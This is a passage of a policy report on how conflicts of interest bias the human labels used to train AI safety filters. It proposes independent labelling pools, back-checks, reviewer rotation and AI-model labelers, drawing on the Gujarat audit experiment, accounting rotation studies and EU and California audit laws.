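Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. When working under the new terms, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a plant's reading as within the limit. This may be the most useful result for labelling, because it suggests a developer can get more honest labels from the people it already has. The evidence is weaker in the smaller sample that includes back-checks, where chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 12% of the time.

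Plants under the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations, though they argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

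An honest report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

More checking alone didn't achieve the same thing. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the project's funder, describes a parallel experiment that raised government inspections from two a year to four. In a preliminary analysis, inspectors cited more violations but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

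### Nobody knows which part worked

The reform was a single package, and the sample was too small to test its four parts separately, but there are some hints about their effects. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But everyone got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. After the colleges had rechecked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm also reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

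Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still get more work. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor has to skip measurements. A developer that adopts only the cheapest part can't cite Gujarat as evidence that it will work.

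Evidence from credit ratings supports changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

The experiment casts doubt on two popular remedies, rotating reviewers and threatening to drop bad ones. The three-year limit and the threat of decertification applied to every plant in the study, and auditors under the old system still falsely passed 29% of readings. Reports might have been worse without those safeguards. But a plant that has to change auditors can pick another lenient one if it chooses the replacement. Developers who regularly switch vendors, or threaten to drop bad ones, can also pick a lenient replacement.

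### A central pool for labels

In a labeling scheme, the developer is in the plant's position, because its rules and products are at stake, and the labelers are in the auditors' position. Somebody other than the developer therefore has to run the pool. A university center or a nonprofit could recruit labelers or vendors, pay them and keep the records for several developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that a lead auditor hold no shares in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. The same rule would suit the pool's staff.

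Developers would pay into the pool a year ahead, under a fixed formula such as a price per label, with no refund if they disliked the results. Gujarat offers little guidance here, because research money funded its pool and the plants paid nothing. A pool funded by one developer is in effect another vendor. With several contributors, no single one can shut the pool down, though it will still depend heavily on each. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Six developers paying equal shares would each supply 17%. Three-year commitments would help, since a developer couldn't leave the month after a bad result.

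The operator would assign items at random among labelers qualified in the subject. The pharmacology student's venom question would go to a randomly chosen toxicologist on the list, and the product team couldn't request one it prefers. The developer would still write the labeling rules and could complain about mistakes, but it couldn't remove a labeler without the operator's agreement.

A separate group would do the back-checks. Ideally it would have its own funding, because an operator that hires both the labelers and their checkers has a reason to find that its labelers did well.

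Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because labelers have no physical measurement to match and paying them for agreement rewards guessing. But Gujarat's formula is still useful because it averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so errors in opposite directions could cancel, leaving mostly lean. A pool could likewise pay a vendor its full fee if the vendor's net lean over a quarter stayed within, say, two points in either direction, regardless of errors on individual items.

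That wouldn't work for individual labelers, because each has too few back-checked items to distinguish bias from chance. It is safer to tie their pay to items with a checkable answer, such as whether a stated dose is correct.

### What it would cost

Take a developer that buys 50,000 labels a month. At ten minutes per item and $16 an hour, they cost about $133,000. If back-checkers take as long and earn as much as the labelers, rechecking 2,000 items adds

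2,000 ÷ 50,000 = 4%

or about $5,300 a month. On the earlier assumptions about how often people disagree, that is enough to detect a lean of a little over two points. Specialists cost more, and so does matching Gujarat's 20% rate.

| Items rechecked each month | Back-checkers' hourly pay | Added cost | Share of labelling bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $16 | $5,300 | 4% |
| 2,000 | $50 | $16,700 | 12.5% |
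| 10,000 | $16 | $26,700 | 20% |
| 10,000 | $50 | $83,300 | 62.5% |

A developer can match Gujarat's rate on borderline items, which matter most, for much less money. If 5,000 of the 50,000 items are borderline, 1,000 back-checks cover 20% of them, and another 1,000 can be spread over the rest. If specialists check the borderline items and ordinary back-checkers check the others, the total is $11,000 a month, or about 8%. The operator has to identify borderline items without looking at the labels, for example by choosing those that an existing filter scores close to its cutoff.

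The sampling rate also affects how likely a labeler is to get caught. If someone gives the employer's preferred answer on 30 borderline items a month, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them will be back-checked at a 4% rate, and at 20% it is almost certain. A single disagreement on a borderline item proves nothing, but the labeler can't count on going unchecked.

These figures exclude the operator's own staff and apply only if the first labels already get ten paid minutes each. In Gujarat, the new flat fee was nearly double the going price, because the old price didn't cover the work. The bill for a developer that now pays for four minutes an item would rise from $53,000 to $133,000 before any rechecking. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of their reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the cleaner air and water at $7,300. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the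 benefit of better safety labels.

### Where labels differ from smokestacks

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. A developer is in the position of both plant and regulator, since its wishes may bias the labels and it also decides what to do about them. If the pool's operator finds a lean, the developer can ignore the finding, as the credit rating agency seems to have done with its surveillance team's warnings. The contract should therefore specify the developer's response in advance. For example, if the lean on any subject exceeds three points for two consecutive months, the developer has to either relabel that subject before it retrains the filter or publish the figure and explain why it didn't relabel.

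The material is also more sensitive than a water sample. Labelers see users' private conversations, attacks that still work and, occasionally, instructions that could be used to kill people. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries already let outsiders work with secrets. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", isolated environments for analyzing sensitive information, and some auditors each see only one part of a business. Back-checkers could read the few most dangerous items on the developer's premises, using machines the pool controls so the developer can't see who decides what. Software also exists for inspecting a model while both sides keep their secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in tests of one such system, though only on small models outside production.

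A developer can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold items. Withholding 100 of the 2,000 items in a sample could hide a lean of up to five percentage points, so the operator should report how many items the developer withheld and why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

Experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes that evaluate advanced AI for safety employ a few hundred people, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies. But the 1,000 borderline back-checks in the example would take 167 hours a month, about one full-time job. A panel of ten or fifteen part-time specialists could do that and cover several subjects. Most of them could come from hospitals, universities and security firms, since judging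 whether an answer would help a poisoner requires expertise in toxicology more than in AI.

The pool's operator may come to share its contributors' point of view. Duflo and colleagues warn that their own results might fade over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for the AI industry, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and it could repeat an audit to check the result. A labelling pool could do something similar on a small scale by having an unrelated group recheck 100 of its back-checked items every quarter.

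A company may prefer to keep the work in-house and ask certain employees to act on the public's behalf. For example, Boeing employees served as representatives of the US aviation regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of these representatives felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

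### Vendors in the middle

Most of this assumes that the pool deals directly with labelers, but there is usually a vendor between the labelers and the developer. In June 2025 Meta agreed to take a 49% stake in one such vendor, Scale AI. The stake was nonvoting (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*), but Fortune reported that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" unit and kept his seat on Scale's board.

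Scale's other customers reacted within days. Google reportedly planned to leave. It had accounted for about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had intended to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Net Influencer's *Google To Cut Ties With Scale AI Following Meta Investment*. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back as well. OpenAI's finance chief first said her company would keep working with Scale, but OpenAI confirmed the same week that it was phasing the work out. It said it had already been winding down and that Scale had met only a small fraction of its data needs (Fortune, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). Its departure is therefore weak evidence of alarm about Meta.

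Fortune described the worry that Meta might learn what its rivals were building. Part-ownership could also bias the labels. Managers who know who owns half the firm may judge that owner's model leniently and a competitor's strictly, since every wrongful block makes the competitor's product slightly worse. There is no public evidence that this happened at Scale, but a back-check could test for it by comparing how the labels lean on the owner's items with how they lean on everyone else's.

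A customer that supplies 17% of a vendor's revenue can effectively threaten to leave. That threat protects the customer's secrets, but it does nothing for people hurt by something the reviewers missed, and they have no contract to cancel. The customer's departure may even make things worse for them, because a vendor that has just lost Google has more reason to please its remaining customers.

Some vendors also sell evaluations of finished models. Scale, for example, has sold training data and published leaderboards that rank its customers' models. If a firm's labels helped train a filter, the firm would be criticizing its own work if it reported that the filter missed too many harms. US law restricts the other services that a financial auditor can sell to a company it audits, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar separation in AI. A vendor shouldn't back-check or evaluate a safeguard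 that it helped to train. Freelancers often work through more than one platform, so the contract should also exclude any individual who labelled the original items.

A pool should ask each vendor to disclose its large shareholders, any director who works for a customer, and any customer that supplies more than a tenth of its revenue. If one of these changes, the pool should be able to end the contract without a penalty.

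### Which rules reach the labels

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It also can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.

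These audits come fairly close to checking individual judgments. Platforms have to report how accurate their automated moderation is and what qualifications their human moderators have, and auditors check whether the platforms complied. But that moderation concerns what users post, so the audits don't cover labels that train a chatbot's safeguards unless the European Commission designates the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, an auditor would examine the labels only when checking compliance with the moderation duties.

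Article 37 also has the platform choose and pay its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The large audit firms have more reputation to lose than a small laboratory in Surat. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with a few large, well-known firms, but they cite recent American history to suggest that this isn't enough without oversight.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed. External evaluators test the finished model, so they might find that it answers too many questions about poisons but not learn that lenient labels were the reason.

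Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, and his colleagues would have outside auditors examine more of the company. In January 2026 he launched the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI helps to set standards but doesn't do audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI's proposal has four levels of assurance, and an audit at the lowest level would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The 2,000 monthly back-checks would cost about $64,000 a year if the checkers were paid at labelers' rates, or $200,000 if they were specialists.

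The proposal lists what auditors may need to see, including model weights, scoring rubrics, board minutes and users' complaints. The list mentions training procedures but not safety labels or labelling rules. It isn't meant to be complete, so an auditor could ask for them, but one who follows it line by line could miss them.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few tests of an alternative to letting companies pay their own auditors. They mention insurers, regulators and industry-wide levies as possible sources of money. They don't recommend any of them yet, but they call for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

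California has since taken the opposite approach in SB 813, one of two laws on AI audits that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The state will designate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the company being assessed pay such a body at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Gujarat's experience suggests this condition is too weak, since an auditor on a flat fee still wants to be hired again. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria, and the law doesn't require any company to have an audit.

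The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling audits that the law covers. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version prohibits them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement.

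Other states are earlier in the process. Virginia ordered a study of verification organizations in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the idea. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a June discussion draft in Congress under which licensed verifiers would monitor the most advanced models for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aims for a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers, according to Fathom's press release. Competition can lower prices and improve methods, but Gujarat's auditors competed too, and if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete partly on leniency.

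| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the reviewer | What the review reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Article 37, Digital Services Act | The platform | Moderation of users' posts |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The finished model |
| AVERI's proposal | Undecided | The whole company; labels possible but not named |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law |
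| A central labelling pool | The operator, at random | The labels |

The measures in the California row could allow audits of labeling. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. SB 813 covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer promised in its framework to have outsiders recheck 2,000 random labels a month and to publish the net lean, an auditor should be able to check whether it did. No law requires this promise, but a customer or an insurer could ask for it before signing a contract.

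## Rotate reviewers without losing what they know

A pool that assigns and pays reviewers independently can still keep the same people on the same work for years. A toxicologist who has judged venom questions that long knows the staff who wrote the labeling rules and may no longer notice what would alarm an outsider. A replacement lacks these ties and habits, but also doesn't know the subject's common pitfalls or why the team settled an earlier dispute as it did. No published study seems to have measured this tradeoff among safety labelers, though researchers have measured it among factory auditors, medical-device inspectors and accountants.

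### New to the factory but not to the job

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from foreign factories often send auditors to check for child labor, blocked fire exits and illegally low wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The five-versus-two-year figure in the table is calculated from the paper's published coefficients.

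| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited that factory before | 4% fewer (6.2 instead of 6.5) |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer (5.9 instead of 6.5) |
| The longest-serving auditor had five years at the company instead of two | Roughly 13% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken nine courses instead of two | About one more per audit |

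Auditors reported more violations when they had more years at the auditing company (third row), but fewer when they had visited the factory before (first row). A veteran who has never visited the factory has both advantages. But if a two-year auditor replaces a five-year veteran who has been there before, the fresh look raises the number of violations reported by about 4%, while the lost experience lowers it by about 13%.

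For labelling, this suggests moving toxicologists between projects and teams while keeping them in toxicology. It also suggests changing who pays before rotating people, since changing the payer made twice as much difference as sending someone new.

The company didn't assign auditors at random, but it told the researchers that it chose them mainly by language and availability. Because factories fix problems over time, Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. Still, a higher count of violations isn't always more accurate. Short and colleagues cite older research in which new government inspectors reported every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones were dangerous. A new labeler who does the same will produce wrongful blocks.

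### When the same inspector comes back

Product recalls are a better test than violation counts, because an inspector can't lower them by being lenient. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) followed US medical device plants for seven years in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* Their data covered 4,767 inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 2,863 recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

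Compared with the rate after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall rate was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results also predicted later recalls less reliably as the investigator got to know the plant. Siemsen explains in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that familiarity may let the plant relax its standards. A product team could similarly learn what a particular reviewer lets through.

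The study's online appendices add two details that matter for a rotation schedule. First, returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to find problems serious enough for official action, so a manager who watched only the verdicts would have seen nothing wrong. Second, the recall risk depended on whether someone else had inspected in between. Each additional consecutive visit by the same investigator was associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher, while returning after a colleague's inspection was associated with one about 40% lower. A reviewer may therefore be able to return after a colleague has taken a turn, which helps when there are few specialists.

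These are correlations. The appendices show no sign that the FDA sent the same people back because a plant had a history of recalls. Plants with the riskiest devices did get more repeat visits, but the researchers adjusted for that. The data include only 171 third visits. INFORMS reports an estimate that rotation would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That estimate assumes that familiarity caused all of the extra risk.

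### What accounting regulators chose

Accountants have argued about rotation for decades. In the United States, the senior accountant who leads a company's audit, called the lead partner, must rotate, but the firm can stay indefinitely. Partners had a seven-year limit from 1978, and Congress cut it to five after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The five-year limit applies to the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work. The SEC, the US securities regulator, said in 2003 that the limit had to balance a "fresh look" against continuity and audit quality.

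Under staff guidance reproduced by PwC (2003), a partner's years leading a company's audit still count if the partner moves to another audit firm. A partner who has led the audit for three years before moving can lead it for only two more, followed by five years away from it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) normally limits an audit partner to seven years with the same client and an audit firm to ten, but countries may set shorter terms or allow extensions. Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022) counted 13 different sets of firm rotation rules across 30 countries. The regulation also requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff one person at a time, according to the text in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*.

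American regulators considered rotating audit firms too. The board that oversees auditors asked for views in 2011 and received 684 letters, most of them against the idea, and it never made a formal proposal.

### Why 128 studies don't settle it

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 favored rotation, 41 opposed it, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed.

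The split exists partly because nobody can observe audit quality directly. Many studies use accruals, the accounting entries that separate a company's reported profit from its cash flow. Accruals rely on estimates, so a poor match with later cash flows may mean that the auditor accepted bad estimates, or only that the business is unpredictable. Other studies count restatements, in which a company corrects its old accounts. A rise in restatements after a new partner arrives could mean that rotation worked as intended, because the newcomer found the predecessor's mistakes.

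Many studies also didn't observe a forced rotation, since 52 of the 80 studies of firm rotation came from countries that had never required it. Researchers there often compared companies that had kept their auditor for a long time with companies that had recently changed. But a company may change auditors because of a dispute or because its accounts are in trouble, so its accounts could look worse whoever audits them. Studies from countries that did require firm rotation, such as Italy, were more favorable to it. South Korea and Indonesia are exceptions, since audit quality there seemed to improve after they dropped the requirement.

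Changing only the audit partner seems to do little. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used the oversight board's private data from 2008 to 2014 and found little sign of a benefit from a fresh look, and no decline in quality over a partner's term. CFO Dive describes that study, which covered 2,385 mandatory rotations, and a smaller study of 171 rotations that found some evidence of more misstatements just after the change.

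The largest recent study, *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025), examined the two kinds of change separately, using 25,756 company-years of Australian data from 2004 to 2023. Accruals quality didn't change after a new partner took over within the same audit firm, whether or not the rules had forced the change. After a company switched audit firms, accruals quality didn't improve in the first year but did from the second year on. This is consistent with a new auditor needing time to learn the client and then doing better than the predecessor. However, companies mostly chose when to switch, and accruals are the study's only measure of audit quality.

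Time limits may still be useful despite the lack of improvement after five years. Australian partners had to leave after five years, so few could have stayed long enough to become complacent. Biswas and colleagues cite Australian research from before the limit, in which quality fell once a partner had served more than seven years.

A new partner in the same firm may also inherit the old partner's view of the client. Federsel, in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, examined the issues that auditors named as most significant in 6,103 yearly reports from 29 European countries. The issues changed considerably when a client got a new firm, but barely when it got a new partner from the same firm. Federsel suggests that firms' standard procedures and gradual handovers may limit what a new partner can change. These results are evidence that a new firm sees the client differently,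 but they don't show that it identifies the right issues.

### Three things a developer can rotate

A developer can move labelers between harm areas, move the work between vendors, or change the person who settles disputed labels.

| What rotates | What it interrupts | What it leaves alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers, across harm areas | Habituation to one kind of material; loyalty to one product team | The employer's and the vendor's interests | Expertise, unless the areas are close |
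| The work, across vendors | A vendor's informal guidance and its managers' ties to the customer | The developer's power to pick a lenient replacement | Everyone is new at once |
| The person who settles disputes | Labelers' guesses about that person; the person's stake in past rulings | The rules, and whoever pays | Memory of earlier cases |

Moving labelers between harm areas works for harassment and hate speech, which require similar skills, but it makes no sense to have a toxicologist judge exploit code. Specialists can instead move between developers' projects in their own field, if a shared pool employs them. Rotation also won't prevent fatigue during a long shift. Ibanez and Toffel found that fatigue made the inspectors they studied more lenient within a single day.

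Rotating vendors probably changes more, judging by Federsel's results, but it is also more disruptive. Gipper and colleagues found in their working paper *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017) that switching audit firms was more disruptive than a planned change of partner. To limit the disruption, a developer could move one harm area at a time to a new vendor and keep each vendor for at least two years.

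The contract should set the rotation dates from the start, and somebody other than the developer should choose the next vendor. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors let the plants choose their next auditor. The limit should also apply to each person, as the SEC's does, so that a freelancer can't move to the new vendor and keep working on the same project.

The person who settles disputes should rotate first, because that person may decide every item on which labelers disagree. Labelers soon learn that person's preferences. A six-month term limits this, and a written log of rulings and the reasons for them preserves most of what the person knew.

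Handovers can also help catch mistakes. Biswas and colleagues describe research by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, which found that Chinese auditors corrected more of their clients' figures in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. Departing partners apparently didn't want their successors to find what they had missed. So the person who settles disputes should know from their first day that their successor will decide 40 randomly chosen cases from their final quarter again, without seeing the earlier rulings.

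### What rotation cannot reach

If every reviewer has the same paymaster and the same rules, each newcomer arrives with the same reason to lean. Suppose that the pay and the rules produce a lean of five percentage points from the first day, and that familiarity adds 0.2 points a month. A reviewer who has stayed for two years leans by

5 + 24 × 0.2 = 9.8 points

If reviewers leave after nine months, their average time served is about four and a half months, and the average lean is

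5 + 4.5 × 0.2 = 5.9 points

Rotation removes most of the lean that reviewers develop on the job, but not the lean they start with. Faster rotation therefore can't bring the total below five points, and it loses more of what reviewers have learned. The figures here are invented, but a developer can estimate its own by comparing back-checks of new and long-serving reviewers. If the two groups lean equally, more rotation would waste money.

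### A schedule for twelve reviewers

Take four harm areas with three reviewers in each. Every quarter, one reviewer in each area leaves and a new one starts. In one area it looks like this, with the months already served when the quarter begins:

| Quarter | Longest-serving | Middle | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 6 months | B, 3 months | C, 0 months |
| 2 | B, 6 months | C, 3 months | D, 0 months |
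| 3 | C, 6 months | D, 3 months | E, 0 months |
| 4 | D, 6 months | E, 3 months | F, 0 months |

Each reviewer serves nine months, and two of the three always have at least three months' experience. The rotation starts with one of the first three reviewers leaving after three months and another after six.

The obvious alternative is to replace all three every nine months. Both plans need 16 new starts a year across the four areas, so they cost the same in training. The difference is in accuracy. Suppose that an experienced reviewer is right on 85% of borderline items and a newcomer on 70% during the first quarter, that their errors are independent, and that the majority decides. With two experienced reviewers and one newcomer, the majority is right

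0.85² + 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.70 ≈ 90%

of the time. Three experienced reviewers would reach 94%, and three newcomers 78%. Replacing everyone at once therefore gives one quarter at 78% and two at 94%, an average of 89%. The average is nearly the same as with staggering, but for three months more than a fifth of the borderline labels are wrong. Gipper and colleagues likewise found that a change was more disruptive when several members of the audit team started at once.

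Under majority voting, two experienced reviewers who share a habit will always outvote the newcomer. The system should keep the newcomer's dissent whenever they disagree with both, and send a random share of these items to an outside specialist.

With six people on each area's list, everyone works for nine months and then has nine months off, but the same people keep serving together in the same order. With eight, the operator can choose each replacement at random from three people who have been away for at least nine months. That requires 32 specialists across the four areas, and a field such as nerve agents may not have eight available. An area with few experts can instead replace one person every six months, so that each serves eighteen months.

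Newcomers also need a handover. Large audit firms have the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one before the change, which preserves knowledge but may also pass on habits. A labelling pool can get most of the benefit by having the newcomer judge a set of items alone before reading the log of rulings and sitting with the person who is leaving. At 20 paid hours for each start and $50 an hour, this costs $16,000 a year for all four areas.

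### Tell a fresh view from a beginner's mistake

The set that the newcomer judges alone can show why newcomers differ from the people already there. Suppose it contains 60 settled items, whose answers someone can check, such as whether a stated dose is lethal, and 60 borderline ones. The longest-serving reviewer judges the same 120 items separately. Here are invented results for two newcomers:

| | Longest-serving reviewer | Newcomer 1 | Newcomer 2 |
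|---|---|---|---|
| Settled items right, out of 60 | 57 | 56 | 46 |
| Missed harms on settled items | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrongful blocks on settled items | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Borderline items flagged, out of 60 | 20 | 32 | 32 |

Each newcomer flags 12 more borderline items than the veteran. Newcomer 2 also gets 14 settled items wrong, wrongly flagging some and missing others, so inexperience probably explains much of that newcomer's difference from the veteran. Newcomer 1 knows the subject as well as the veteran does and differs only on items where the answer is open.

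Suppose Newcomer 1 alone saw harm in 15 borderline items and the veteran alone saw it in 3. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The newcomer may be noticing harm the veteran now misses, or may be flagging too much, as new inspectors do. To find out, the operator gives the 18 disputed items to specialists from outside the reviewer pool, who don't know which reviewer said what. If they find danger in 12 of the newcomer's 15, the veteran has probably grown too lenient. If they find it in only 3, the newcomer is overcautious and needs to see more harmless examples.

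After three months, the newcomers judge another 120 items drawn at random from the same stock. If Newcomer 2 now gets 55 settled items right and flags 21 borderline ones, Newcomer 2 seems to have learned the subject. Suppose Newcomer 1 also drops from 32 flags to 21, with the same score as before on the settled items. Newcomer 1 already knew the subject, so they have most likely adopted the team's standard. That is good if the specialists had sided with the veteran. If the specialists had sided with Newcomer 1, the team has taught a good reviewer to miss harms, and the pool should review what it tells new people in their first three months.

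One newcomer may be unusual, so the operator should wait for a year's results, from 16 starts, before changing the schedule. The comparison also can't detect a bias that the newcomer and the veteran share, so the specialists should judge the disputed items and a random sample of the items on which the two agreed.

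## Decide whether an AI model can replace or check a conflicted labeler

A newcomer and a veteran can share a bias because the same company pays them both. An AI model has no salary to lose, and developers already use models to label safety data. Using a model removes some of the pressures on human labelers, but the developer still writes the rules and also chooses the model.

### How a model labels from written rules

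OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a policy and an item to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. To change a rule, the developer edits the policy and runs the items again. An ordinary filter is trained on thousands of labelled examples, not on the policy itself, so a new rule requires new labels and more training.

The model is a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI doesn't say who employed the experts. If they favored the company, the tool may have learned to favor it too.

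*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic likewise produces labelled training data from its written rules.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model judged each item under several policies, and an item counted as correct only if every verdict matched the answer key. The larger version of the model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, since a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47%. But OpenAI concedes that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better.

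People still write the rules and settle the hard cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how this works at Cisco, which sells AI security products. A person points out a bad verdict, such as professional criticism labelled as harassment. A model redrafts the rule and checks for contradictions, and the person accepts or rejects the draft. Cisco's harassment rules are now over 300 lines long, more than most people can keep in mind while labelling.

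Berlin and Swanda gave the same rules to three people and three models and counted how often each group failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended harm:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The test used only 392 conversations, so the gap for harassment amounts to about two conversations. The gap for non-violent crime is large, and Berlin and Swanda found mistakes behind the disagreements between people and models. Some people had put an item in a neighboring category, and others had flagged alarming words without applying the rule. But Cisco's own staff decided who was right, and agreement among models is no better proof of accuracy than agreement among people.

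People also check samples of the model's labels. For *Statutory AI* (2026), they verified 278 of 1,000 prompts that a model had classified. This number comes from a standard formula for a margin of error of five percentage points:

384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 278

The five-point margin of error applies to a single overall percentage. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts are harmful, a sample of 278 contains only about 28 of them. If the model missed a fifth of those, the margin of error on its miss rate would be about 13 points.

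### What a model removes, and what goes with it

An AI model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or worry about its next contract. Berlin and Swanda warn that a model can give different verdicts on the same borderline item in different runs, but there is no reason for those differences to depend on the time of day.

Using a model also makes relabelling cheap. At five cents an item, it would label the central pool's 50,000 items for $2,500 instead of about $133,000. A developer could then compare old and new rules on all its items instead of a fixed set of 400.

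The same speed lets a product team loosen a safeguard in an afternoon, without briefing a vendor or answering labelers' questions. OpenAI says it often launches a model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. That is sensible, but each adjustment needs the same evidence and approval as any other rule change.

A developer that replaces its labelers with a model also loses people who might object. A contractor who read Meta's clause on romantic chats with children could have told someone, while a model applying it would have approved thousands of such chats without anyone hearing a complaint.

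A model also doesn't provide the independence that makes majority voting useful. Taking the majority of five runs from one model removes some random errors, but any bias it has will remain in all five.

### Whose line the model follows

According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the user's own definitions and thresholds will guide the model's labels. Other models don't always follow the user's definitions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges under changed definitions of "unsafe". One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information about a sensitive subject unsafe.

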